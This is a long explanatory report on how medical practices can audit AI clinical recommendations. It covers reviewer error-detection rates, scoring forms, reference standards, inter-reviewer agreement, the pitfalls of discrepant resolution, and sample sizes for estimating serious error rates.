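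Review still took physicians about 60% as long as a full consultation by text, though this comparison is rough because the consultation times came from an earlier study. The reviewers also found the work tiring.

A reviewer can cancel the benefit of review by introducing serious errors into a small share of the sound recommendations. If the tool makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer who catches 30% of them and corrects them properly removes six. If the same reviewer introduces a serious error into more than six of the 980 sound recommendations, or about 0.6%, patients would be safer without the review.

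The 13 cases that got worse do not prove that g-AMIE's reviewers crossed that line, because most bad edits do less harm than a serious error. Dropping one plausible diagnosis from a list matters much less than stopping a dangerous prescription. But a practice cannot assume that an experienced physician's changes are improvements, so somebody has to check a sample of them too.

The g-AMIE reviewers were also limited to the transcript the AI saw, so they could add judgement but no new facts. A clinician in a real practice can often add facts by remembering the patient, phoning her or opening the hospital letter. If a tool reasons better than the person reviewing it, the reviewer is likely to contribute mainly by supplying information that the tool never received.

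### Edits as a sign of checking

Many systems record how much clinicians change the AI's text, but these figures do not necessarily show careful review. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports them for a two-month pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians created 7,545 notes. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of these notes, and physicians had left 14.9% of the 960 unedited. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed an average of 69.3%.

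The physicians also rated 356 draft notes for safety, and 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. If the 143 unedited notes were as likely as any others to contain such an error, about eight of them would have had one. The true number could be much lower, since physicians may have left those notes alone because they were good. Taylor did not link the editing data to the ratings, so the study does not show how many unedited notes contained these errors.

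Most edits had little to do with safety. The physicians found no concern in 68% of the notes they rated, yet they edited 85% of the notes for which the vendor had data, so much of that editing must have been about style or completeness. The amount of editing also varied by specialty, with a median of 34% of words changed in ear, nose and throat medicine and about 8% in family practice. A family physician who changes 2% of the words may be careless, or may have simple visits and tolerate imperfect prose. The low figure is a reason to read that physician's notes, which is the only way to tell.

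Patient messages vary even more. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing AI drafts would need by comparing them with replies clinicians had written. Their data came from a health system at Dartmouth, in New England, and no patient received an AI draft. The score combined how much of the clinician's reply was already in the draft with how much of the draft the clinician would keep.

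By this measure, the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%, about the same as the 24% reduction when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another. Two competent clinicians can answer the same message with largely different content, so a heavy edit may reflect a preference and is weak evidence that the draft was wrong.

Some differences do matter clinically. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on a drug for acid reflux who wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft said she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. This kind of omission seems to be common. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with about 2% of drafts from the smaller models that Seegmiller and colleagues tested without special instructions or training.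 A reviewer can correct every sentence in such a draft without adding the missing question.

Editing also uses up the time that drafts are supposed to save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a study at New York University in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if clinicians can keep more than 70% of it. If they have to change 75% of it, he says, writing from scratch may be quicker. Checking one laboratory value in the chart could easily take longer than the 20 seconds saved, so a practice that adopts drafts to save time gives its clinicians a reason to skip checks needed for safety.

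### How much the simulations can be trusted

Most of this evidence comes from small groups of physicians working on invented cases. With 13, 20 or 44 participants, each estimate has a wide margin of error. But the studies covered different tasks, countries and kinds of error, and in every study physicians fell well short of catching all the errors.

The error rates were also artificial. Biro and colleagues put errors in 22% of the drafts, and the Pakistani researchers put them in half of the cases. This could bias the results in either direction. Planted errors may be harder to notice than natural ones, but a physician who sees a mistake in one of every five drafts has more reason to stay alert than one who sees a mistake in one of every fifty, so reviewers in a real clinic might do worse.

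Most of the studies used models that were old by late 2026 standards: GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for g-AMIE. Newer models would greatly change how often errors occur, but would have less effect on how well people spot the ones that remain. Model quality hardly matters when researchers plant the errors, as Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again did in three of six cases in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which used the newer ChatGPT-5.1. In practice, a better model's mistakes might be harder to spot, because a reviewer who has seen hundreds of good recommendations has learned to expect another.

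The lack of consequences is a more serious weakness, because a physician may send a sloppy reply to an invented patient and still be careful with a real one. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, offers some support for this view. The researchers trained a program to distinguish physicians' notes from visits with and without the chatbot's help, and it did little better than guessing. They take this as strong evidence that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying but less informative about rare errors, because a few bad recommendations could enter the notes without changing the overall pattern. The result would also be the same if the physicians had ignored the chatbot's good ideas.

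In the 2024 sample from Penda's clinics, clinicians kept the harmful advice out of their final notes in 48 of 115 cases (42%), which is not far from the rate in the simulations. This is a more direct test because it involved decisions about real patients, although the clinicians had asked for the advice themselves and were not formally reviewing it.

### A figure to plan with

The studies measured different things, so the percentages below are only roughly comparable. In the Spanish simulation, for instance, a physician who avoided the assistant's wrong diagnosis may have chosen another wrong one.

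| Study | Task | Wrong advice that clinicians did not follow or send |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Drafted messages, planted errors | 25% to 35% |
| Pakistani trial | Written cases, planted errors | About 50% of the flawed advice that physicians looked at |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Simulated visits, natural errors | 43% |
| Agweyu and colleagues, safety review | Real visits in Kenya, natural errors | 42% |

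A practice that has not measured how many errors its own reviewers catch could assume about 30% for quick review of messages and renewals. Biro's simulation, the closest match to that work, gave the lowest figures. For slower review, with time to think about the case and consult references, 40% to 50% is more plausible. None of these studies tested renewals, so the figure for them is an extrapolation.

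If clinicians reviewed all 200 of a practice's weekly recommendations and caught 30% of the serious errors, an average of one to four serious errors a week would still reach patients. Reducing the tool's error rate from 2% to 1% would prevent more harm than raising the share of errors that reviewers catch from 30% to 60%. Over 1,000 recommendations, the first change would leave seven errors uncaught and the second would leave eight.

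## How does a reviewer decide whether a recommendation is sound?

An auditor can miss errors just as easily as the clinician who approved them. If a tool makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 recommendations and the auditor catches 30% of them, the measured error rate will be 0.6% instead of 2%, and the tool will seem more than three times as safe as it is. An audit therefore needs a slower and stricter method than ordinary sign-off.

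### Judging the case before seeing the answer

The reviewer first reads the source record (the medication list, recent results, incoming letters and the patient's own words) without reading the AI's summary. Before looking at the recommendation, the reviewer writes down their own decision in a line or two. For a renewal, the decision covers whether to renew, for how long, what else has to happen and how soon. For a patient message, it lists the points a safe reply must contain. The reviewer then opens the AI's answer and compares it with the written decision.

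The order matters because reviewers tend to agree with an answer they can see. In the Spanish simulation, physicians' first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong suggestion in 57% of cases when they could see it and in 40% when they could not. That difference could be due to chance, but there is also a more basic reason to judge first. A reference standard that incorporates a new test's results will tend to agree with them, so FDA guidance on studies of diagnostic tests recommends setting the standard independently of those results.

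The reviewer's first judgement can also be wrong. If the AI's answer points to something in the chart that the reviewer overlooked, the reviewer should change the verdict but keep the original on record, since many such changes would show that the reviewer needs help too. Because many cases have several acceptable answers, the reviewer should ask whether a careful clinician who had read the whole record could defend the AI's recommendation, even if the reviewer would have done something else. Otherwise the audit will mostly measure how closely the AI matches the reviewer's habits.

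### A scoring form

Taylor describes a short form that the University of California, Davis, built for AI-written visit notes. Physicians marked whether a note wrongly included something, left something out, invented something or showed bias, and rated the severity of each fault from 0 to 5. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds. That figure understates the time a review takes, because it excludes reading and the physicians were rating notes of visits they had conducted themselves. Zeltzer and colleagues report that reviewers in the K Health study, who had to learn each case from the record, spent about 20 minutes on each one.

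The Davis team did not try to validate its form rigorously. Each physician rated only their own visits, so the pilot could not show whether two physicians would give the same note the same score. The form below adapts the idea to recommendations, and it is also unvalidated until a practice measures how consistently its reviewers use it.

| Item | 0: sound | 1: minor fault | 2: major fault |
|---|---|---|---|
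| Factual accuracy | The facts match the source record | A fact is wrong but does not affect the decision | A wrong or outdated fact affects the decision |
| Fit with guidelines | Follows them, or departs for a good reason | Small departure with little effect on care | Unjustified departure that changes a drug, test or referral |
| Fit with this patient | Suits the patient's conditions, drugs, results and wishes | Needs a small adjustment | Unsuitable for this patient |
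| Omissions | Nothing necessary is missing | A useful step is missing | A necessary question, test, warning or follow-up is missing |
| Urgency | Right time frame | Somewhat too fast or too slow | Slow enough to risk harm, or a needless emergency referral |

Urgency has its own line because reviewers can easily overlook it in an otherwise good plan. Vedadi and colleagues show a real g-AMIE note that did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. A separate item for escalation in their rating scheme revealed the omission.

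The reviewer then rates the worst harm that could plausibly follow if someone acted on the recommendation. The rating stays the same even if a colleague stopped the recommendation in time, because it describes the tool's advice.

| Severity | Plausible result if followed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No harm | A reply uses the patient's former surname |
| 1: minor | Inconvenience or brief discomfort | An unnecessary routine blood test |
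| 2: moderate | Temporary harm that ordinary outpatient care can put right | An antibiotic for a cold, causing diarrhoea |
| 3: serious | A hospital stay or lasting injury | Continuing a drug that is damaging the kidneys |
| 4: critical | Death or immediate danger to life | Advising a patient with signs of a heart attack to wait for an appointment |

Levels 3 and 4 count as serious errors. The worst fault sets the severity, and the reviewer should not add the item scores together. The Davis form, for example, gave each of its four items one point, minus 0.2 for every step of severity. A note with a single fault of the highest severity scores 3.0 out of 4, while a note with three faults at severity 2 scores 2.8. The second note gets the lower score, although only the first contains a potentially imminent danger.

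Written definitions still leave a lot to judgement. Davis physicians gave a 2 to a note that reported an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) as an echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart). They gave a 5 to one that left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed. Both ratings may be right in context, but a new reviewer couldn't arrive at them from the definitions alone. A practice should collect its own examples of each rating and add to them whenever reviewers disagree.

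### Scoring the lisinopril renewal

Suppose the scanned letter about the woman on lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor (a type of blood pressure drug), gives a potassium level of 5.9 mmol/L, above the usual upper limit of about 5.0. Her kidney function has also fallen by a third. But the laboratory table that the renewal system reads still shows a potassium of 4.6 from eleven months ago.

A reviewer who opens the letter might write: "Do not renew for 90 days. Phone today, pause lisinopril, repeat potassium and kidney tests within a day, ask about salt substitutes and other drugs." Some salt substitutes consist largely of potassium and would not appear on the medication list. The reviewer then opens the AI's recommendation, which is to renew for 90 days because the latest potassium is normal and the patient reports no side effects.

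Factual accuracy scores 2, because the "latest" potassium is out of date and the decision depended on it. Fit with guidelines also scores 2. An unchanged renewal would be defensible at a potassium of 4.6 but not at 5.9, so the reviewer has to get the facts right before scoring this line. The other three lines also score 2, because the renewal is unsuitable for this patient, omits the repeat test and the phone call, and allows 90 days for something that needs attention within a day.

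The error is serious, but reviewers might score its severity differently. One might choose 4 because high potassium can cause a fatal heart rhythm, while another might choose 3 because symptoms would probably bring her to a hospital first.

All five bad scores come from one unread letter. The form therefore needs a line for the cause, in this case "result in scanned letter, not read by system". That line is probably more useful to the practice than the scores, because it identifies which other renewals to search for.

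### Which answer counts as right?

The reviewer in this example used a clinical judgement based on the full record as the reference standard. A practice could instead compare the recommendation with what the treating clinician did, with a guideline or with what later happened to the patient.

The treating clinician's decision is the easiest standard to use because it is already in the chart, but it can be badly misleading. In the K Health study, the software and the physician differed on at least one part of the diagnosis or plan in 43% of visits. The study's reviewers, who were not independent of the software's maker, rated only 14% of its recommendations inadequate or potentially harmful. A practice that counted every difference as an AI error would have reported about three times as many errors as the reviewers found. It would also have missed any error that the AI and the clinician shared.

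Guidelines are more consistent and work well for narrow rules, such as when to check potassium, but they are weaker on exceptions. For example, the K Health reviewers considered a patient's travel plans when judging an antibiotic for a borderline sinus infection. A recommendation can also follow the guideline perfectly but rely on wrong facts about the patient. In the safety review of Penda's tool, most of the harmful advice agreed with local guidelines.

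Later outcomes are a poor standard for judging a single recommendation, though they can reveal a diagnosis that nobody suspected at the time. The woman on lisinopril might feel fine after another 90 days of tablets even though the renewal was dangerous, and a patient can deteriorate after excellent advice. Reviewers who know about a bad outcome may also judge the advice more harshly, so they should score the recommendation before looking at the outcome. An unexpected hospital visit is still a good reason to pull a case for review.

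For most clinical questions, the best of these standards is an expert panel that judges each case without knowing what the AI advised, but it is also the most expensive. Agweyu and colleagues describe how Penda's trial used such a panel to judge treatment failures, with a third physician settling disagreements between the first two. A small practice can get much of the benefit by having two clinicians score cases separately. It can also agree in advance on criteria for common situations, such as the potassium level above which a clinician should review every renewal. Experts can still miss the same things, particularly if they all read the same incomplete record.

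### Agreement in Doctronic's 500 visits

Doctronic, the company in Utah's renewal pilot, judged its AI against the treating clinician's decisions. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI with clinicians in 500 consecutive urgent care video visits. Before seeing a clinician, each patient chatted with the AI, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output) compared the AI's note with the clinician's and rated the top diagnoses as matching in 81% of visits and the plans as compatible in 99.2%.

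These results measure agreement, but the agreement was not independent because the clinicians received the AI's note before they saw the patient. If a clinician accepted a wrong plan from the AI, the study would count it as a match. In the sample notes the study reproduces, clinicians repeatedly wrote "see intake" instead of recording the history again, and one wrote that they had reviewed the intake's plan of care with the patient.

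The compatibility test was also easy to pass, because a plan that offers a conditional treatment for each possible diagnosis will be compatible with almost anything a clinician does. One patient had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI's leading diagnosis was a viral throat infection, and its plan included a strep test, amoxicillin if the test was positive, a test for glandular fever and rehydration fluids. The clinician diagnosed strep throat and decided to treat it. The LLM judge marked the diagnoses as different but the plans as compatible.

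The same judge also rated, on a separate scale, how similarly a clinician would interpret the case from each note, and the pairs averaged only 6.1 out of 10. Zeltzer and colleagues used a much stricter rule, which required the diagnosis group, the drug and its dose, the type of tests and the referrals all to match, and found full agreement in 57% of visits. The stricter rule probably accounts for much of the gap between 57% and 99.2%, but not all of it, because the systems and patients also differed.

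Hayat and colleagues, all of whom own shares in Doctronic, acknowledge that their findings show agreement, not accuracy, but Doctronic's website presents the 99.2% under the heading "Accurate Answers". In its proposal to the state, which is attached to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the company cites both figures as evidence that the AI's decisions are comparable to those of human providers. The study tested urgent care advice, so it would provide little evidence about renewals even if all the matches were correct.

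The agreement with Utah requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI's approvals and refusals. Those figures will be more informative if the physicians judge each renewal before seeing the AI's decision.

### When two reviewers disagree

Suppose the woman's potassium were 5.3 and her kidney function stable. One good clinician might accept a 90-day renewal with a blood test in two weeks, and another might allow only 30 days. If a single reviewer scores every case, the reported error rate depends partly on who that reviewer is. To find out how much, two reviewers can score the same cases without seeing each other's results.

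Simple percentage agreement makes reviewers look better than they are, because when most recommendations are sound, two people who rarely find fault will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The table shows three imaginary pairs of reviewers, each rating 100 recommendations.

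| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say sound | 85 | 90 | 45 |
| Only the first says unsound | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says unsound | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both say unsound | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | −0.05 | 0.80 |

The reviewers in pair A agree on 90% of the recommendations, and each calls 90% of them sound. By chance alone, both would say "sound" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "unsound" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. *Cepheid Xpert® Flu/RSV and Seegene Allplex™ RP1 show high diagnostic agreement*, a comparison of two flu tests, lists the usual labels of "moderate" agreement for a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. The reviewers in pair B also agree 90% of the time, but they never flag the same recommendation.

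Kappa's weakness is that it depends on how common errors are. Pair C has a much higher kappa than pair A partly because half of its recommendations are unsound. In a practice where perhaps 2% are unsound, a few cases can change kappa considerably. The FDA discourages relying on overall agreement or kappa alone and recommends publishing the full table of counts. A practice can also calculate how many of the recommendations flagged by either reviewer were flagged by both. For pair A that is 5 of 15, which is more worrying than 90% overall agreement and easier to explain to staff.

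Published agreement between reviewers varies widely. Physicians in the 2025 Penda study reached a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.29 on whether a visit contained an error. Zeltzer and colleagues report 0.756 on their four-level scale, but that figure is based on final scores, many of which the reviewers recorded after discussing the case together. Discussion brings scores closer, so a practice measuring how consistently its reviewers use the form should calculate kappa from the scores they gave before any discussion.

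Someone then has to settle disagreements between reviewers, a step called adjudication. In the K Health study, a third reviewer joined whenever the first two differed by more than one level, and all three discussed the case, seeking consensus but not forcing it. The third reviewer was needed in 114 of the 199 visits where the software and the physician had differed, but in only 2 of the 85 reviewed visits where they had agreed. Those 85 cases may have been easier, but the reviewers could also see both answers, and the agreement may have reassured them.

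A small practice can ask a third clinician to decide whenever one reviewer finds a serious error and the other does not. The third clinician should read the record before seeing the two scores. If the practice has no third clinician, the two reviewers can discuss the case with the chart open and mark it unresolved if they still disagree. Discarding unresolved cases would bias the result. The practice can instead calculate the rate twice, counting unresolved cases once as serious errors and once as not, an approach the FDA suggests for unclear test results. With three agreed serious errors and two unresolved cases among 100 recommendations, the practice would report a rate of 3% to 5%.

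### Why some agreements need a second look

If the second reviewer sees only the cases where the first reviewer disagreed with the AI, the second review can only change the result in the AI's favour. A busy practice will be tempted to limit the second review in this way because scoring every case twice takes a lot of time.

Having a second reviewer check only the cases where the first reviewer disagreed with the AI can make the estimate of how many recommendations were sound less accurate, even if the second reviewer makes no mistakes. Suppose the first reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations, agrees with 900 and disagrees with 100. The second reviewer examines the 100 disagreements and sides with the AI in 40, so the practice reports that 94% of the recommendations were sound. But if the first reviewer was also wrong about 45 of the 900 agreements, perhaps because neither the reviewer nor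 the AI had seen the relevant letter, only 855 of those were sound. Adding the 40 gives 895, or 89.5%, which is closer to the first reviewer's 90% than to the reported 94%.

Even a second reviewer who decided each of the 100 disagreements by coin toss, without reading the cases, would side with the AI about 50 times and raise the reported figure to 95%.

Laboratory scientists call the practice of re-examining only the disagreements "discrepant resolution" or "discrepancy analysis". According to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, experts typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates. The FDA knows of no valid way to use it to estimate a test's accuracy.

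In the Doctronic study, a physician re-reviewed only the 97 visits in which the LLM judge had found different top diagnoses, and decided that in 36 of them the diagnoses were the same but worded differently. Adding those to the judge's 405 matches would raise agreement from 81% to 88%. (The 405 and the 97 add up to 502, so one count must be slightly off.) The judge could also have matched diagnoses that were different. For example, its instructions for comparing the longer lists of diagnoses treated "lower back pain" and "sciatica" as consistent. The physician did not re-review the matches, so any mistakes of that kind stayed in the total.

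The same physician preferred the AI's note in 35 of the 97 visits and the clinician's in 9, and could not decide in 17. This suggests that a disagreement is often not the AI's fault, but the evidence is weak because the physician could recognise the AI's distinctive notes after a few pairs. A practice will find it much easier to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has written a judgement than to disguise which notes the AI wrote.

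Giving the second reviewer a random sample of the agreements as well corrects this problem. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, the second reviewer could re-check 100 of the 900 agreements and would expect to find about five that were wrong. Each of the 100 represents nine agreements, so five errors imply about 45 among the 900. Adding the 60 confirmed errors among the disagreements makes 105, and the estimate returns to 89.5%. The estimate is imprecise because it relies on five errors in a sample of 100. The share of sound recommendations could be from about 84% to 92.5%, but that range still excludes the inflated 94%.

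Zeltzer and colleagues did this on a larger scale, reviewing all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the 262 agreements. They counted each of the 85 as 3.08 visits to represent all 262. For the sample to be useful, the second reviewer should not know which cases were agreements and should judge every case from the source record.

### Questions the AI never asked

Even two careful reviewers can both be wrong if they see only what the AI collected. In Doctronic's sore throat case, the AI's note omitted that the patient's daughter had been diagnosed with strep a few days earlier. The clinician learned this during the visit, and it helped justify the treatment. A reviewer with only the AI's note would have had little reason to question viral infection as the leading diagnosis, and would have entered 0 on the omissions line.

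The K Health reviewers had transcripts of the video visits, so they could identify information missing from the chat. They explained their ratings for 111 visits in which the software and the physician received different scores and at least one scored poorly. In about one in ten of these, the physician did better because the patient's account had changed since the chat or because the physician could see something on video, such as bleeding on the surface of the eye. Much of the software's advice in those visits would have looked reasonable to a reviewer who had only the chat.

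History-taking remains a weak point even in newer systems that talk with patients by voice and video. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports 120 simulated visits, 30 of them with an AI "co-clinician" and 30 with primary care physicians. The AI came fairly close to the physicians on diagnosis (73% against 84%) and management plans (82% against 90%). One of its largest shortfalls was in taking a thorough past history and asking about symptoms elsewhere in the body. Reviewers who graded only the management plans would miss this larger gap.

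A question can also draw a true but misleading answer. Doctronic's protocol for renewals in Utah includes asking whether the patient has completed the appropriate monitoring tests. The woman on lisinopril could truthfully answer that she had a blood test ten days ago. Her answer would make the renewal look safer, although the test result is the reason not to renew.

To catch such gaps, the reviewer needs a short written list of questions for each common type of request before opening the transcript. For an ACE inhibitor, the list would cover the latest potassium and kidney results from any laboratory, recent illness with vomiting or diarrhoea, and new drugs or supplements. The reviewer marks each question as answered, denied by the patient or never asked. When a summary lists no side effects, only the transcript can show whether the patient denied them or was never asked.

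Some gaps will remain until somebody contacts the patient. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's work could request a follow-up consultation if they thought its findings lacked support, and an auditor needs a similar option. The form should include "cannot judge from this record", and the practice should phone at least some of the patients whose cases are marked that way. It should separately report the cases that stay unclear, because counting them as sound would make a tool that asks too few questions look better than it is.

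## How many recommendations should be checked, and which ones?

The reviewers in the K Health study spent about 20 minutes on each case. At that pace, a small practice with 200 AI recommendations a month would need 67 hours to review them all, so it will have to review a sample instead. Because serious errors are rare, a small sample will often contain none, even when the tool makes several a month.

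### The chance of finding an error

Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 1% of its recommendations. A reviewer who picks one at random has a 99% chance of picking one without a serious error. The chance of picking two in a row without one is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. For 30 in a row it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or 74%. The reviewer therefore has only a 26% chance of finding at least one error in 30 checks. For an error rate p and n checks, the formula is:

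chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Serious error rate | 20 checks | 30 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 14% | 39% | 78% | 598 |
| 1% | 18% | 26% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 2% | 33% | 45% | 87% | over 99% | 149 |
| 3% | 46% | 60% | 95% | over 99% | 99 |
| 5% | 64% | 79% | 99% | over 99% | 59 |

Most people check far fewer than 299 cases. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that AI practitioners often put together only 10 to 50 test cases. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain no errors about 60% of the time.

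### What a clean sample proves

If a reviewer checks 100 recommendations and finds no serious errors, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of serious errors is still about 3%. This limit is the error rate p at which a sample of n recommendations would have only a 5% chance of containing no serious errors, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, the solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 checks with no serious errors, the limit is about 1%.

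Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They credit the formula to the statistician James Hanley and give it for samples of more than 30. Penda's early audit found nothing unsafe in 99 cases, so the rule gives an upper limit of 3% on the rate of unsafe cases.

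The upper limit is deliberately pessimistic and should not be used as a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use it to compare treatments may mix methods. Suppose tool A has no serious errors in 100 checks and tool B has two in 100. Someone who applies the rule of three to A and simple division to B would report 3% for A and 2% for B, making B look safer despite its worse record. A fair comparison uses the same method for both tools.

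Online calculators may also give a slightly higher limit than the rule of three. Many compute a two-sided interval, which has an upper limit of about 3.7/n for a sample with no errors.

### When the sample contains errors

A practice that finds three serious errors in 150 checks has an observed rate of 2%, but it might have found one or six in a different 150. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the practice drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

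The textbook method adds and subtracts a margin of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For three errors in 150 checks, it gives an interval from −0.2% to 4.2%, and a negative error rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For x errors in n checks, its limits are:

[x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84)

With x = 3 and n = 150, the part in square brackets is 4.92 ± 3.87. Dividing by 153.84 gives an interval from 0.7% to 5.7%. The practice now knows that the tool makes serious errors, but not whether they are frequent enough to justify switching it off.

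A small sample can leave wide uncertainty even when every item checked is confirmed. In *One note in three* (2026), LLMs searched AI-written visit notes for errors, and an independent clinician checked 12 of the reported errors and confirmed all of them. The interval for the share of reported errors that were real ran from 75.8% to 100%.

Larger samples make the estimated error rate more precise, but only slowly. In the randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts judged 42 of 1,000 red-alert outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, which gives an interval of 3.1% to 5.6% for the true rate. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, suggest that a clinic expecting serious harm in about 1% of cases should review about 1,000 cases, so that it can expect to see ten with serious harm. They describe this as the minimum for detecting harm and too few for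 a precise estimate. Finding ten errors in 1,000 checks would leave a range of 0.5% to 1.8% for the true rate.

Amoei and colleagues want clinics to find out whether the clinician and the model tend to be wrong on the same cases, since a second opinion is worth little if they are. This takes a far larger sample than measuring the model's error rate. In their worked example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so both would be wrong in 0.71% by chance. To pass the audit, a clinic has to show that the overlap is less than 1.2 times that figure. Even if the errors were independent, only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases would pass, and only 60% of audits with 20,000. A small practice can't answer this question on its own, so it should concentrate on the model's error rate.

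### Why 10% is the wrong kind of target

Checking a fixed share of recommendations, such as 10%, can miss serious errors. A practice with 200 recommendations a month would check 20. If the tool makes serious errors 2% of the time, the practice will find at least one in about one month out of three and none in the other two.

A large organisation with 20,000 recommendations a month would make 2,000 checks under the same 10% policy. It would expect to find 40 serious errors, and the interval for its error rate would run from about 1.5% to 2.7%. That many checks is ample and could be wasteful, since 300 would almost certainly reveal the problem.

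The number of recommendations checked matters much more than the share, because each random check provides about the same information whether the list has 2,000 entries or 2 million. The size of the list matters only when the sample covers a large part of it. Statisticians then multiply the margin of error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the length of the list and n is the number checked. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes a manual check of 1,000 of 19,405 research records that software had labelled. The correction reduces the largest possible margin of error from 3.1 percentage points to 3.0.

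The correction is larger for a small practice. If exactly four of a month's 200 recommendations contain serious errors, the practice needs 105 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 149 from an unlimited supply at the same 2% error rate. That is still more than half the month's recommendations. The smaller number applies only to that month and would not be enough to judge how the tool will do next month.

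The practice can also combine results from several months. At 20 checks a month, it would reach 149 checks in the eighth month. By then the tool would have made about 32 serious errors, and the vendor might have replaced the model. It would be better to do most of the checking in the first few weeks, when the practice knows least about the tool. If the practice looks at the results every month, it also needs a stopping rule.

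### Reviewers who miss errors

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only a proportion s of errors (the reviewer's sensitivity), the chance that a check reveals an error falls from p to p × s. The upper limit on the error rate after a sample in which the reviewer finds no errors then rises from 3/n to about 3/(n × s).

For quick review of messages and renewals, the simulations suggested a sensitivity of about 30%. At that level, 300 clean checks provide no more evidence than 90 by a perfect reviewer, so the upper limit on the error rate is 3.3% instead of the 1% that a perfect reviewer's 300 checks would give. The table shows how many clean checks a practice needs to rule out different error rates.

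| Error rate to rule out | Perfect reviewer | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 150 | 250 | 500 |
| 3% | 100 | 167 | 333 |
| 5% | 60 | 100 | 200 |

Sensitivity is uncertain. It ranged from 11% to 47% in the patient-message simulation, and across that range, 300 checks that found no errors would give an upper limit on the error rate of between 9.1% and 2.1%. *One note in three* cites a vendor's study in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians found at most about a quarter of the faulty notes. The automated reviewer may have been too strict, and the vendor had an interest in showing that it outperformed people, but the result is close to the 30% from the simulations.

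When the sample does contain errors, the simplest correction is to divide the observed rate by s. That works only if the reviewer never marks a sound recommendation as wrong. Otherwise the calculation also needs the reviewer's specificity, c, which is the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer correctly passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from the two ways in which a reviewer can flag a recommendation:

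share flagged = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

The first term covers the real errors that the reviewer catches, and the second covers the false alarms. Solving for the true error rate gives:

p = (share flagged + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

If a reviewer with a sensitivity of 60% flags 4% of recommendations, the true error rate is 6.7% with no false alarms, 3.4% if the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of sound recommendations, and 1.8% if the reviewer wrongly flags 3% of them. A practice is unlikely to know its false-alarm rate to within a percentage point, so it can't rely much on the corrected figure. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1, which is the case for reviewers who miss most errors.

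A practice can avoid most of this difficulty by having a second clinician check each serious error the first reviewer reports against the source record, which removes most false alarms. Dividing by s then allows for the errors that the first reviewer missed, which would otherwise bias the result in the tool's favour. The second clinician may also reject some real errors, so s should ideally describe the whole two-step process.

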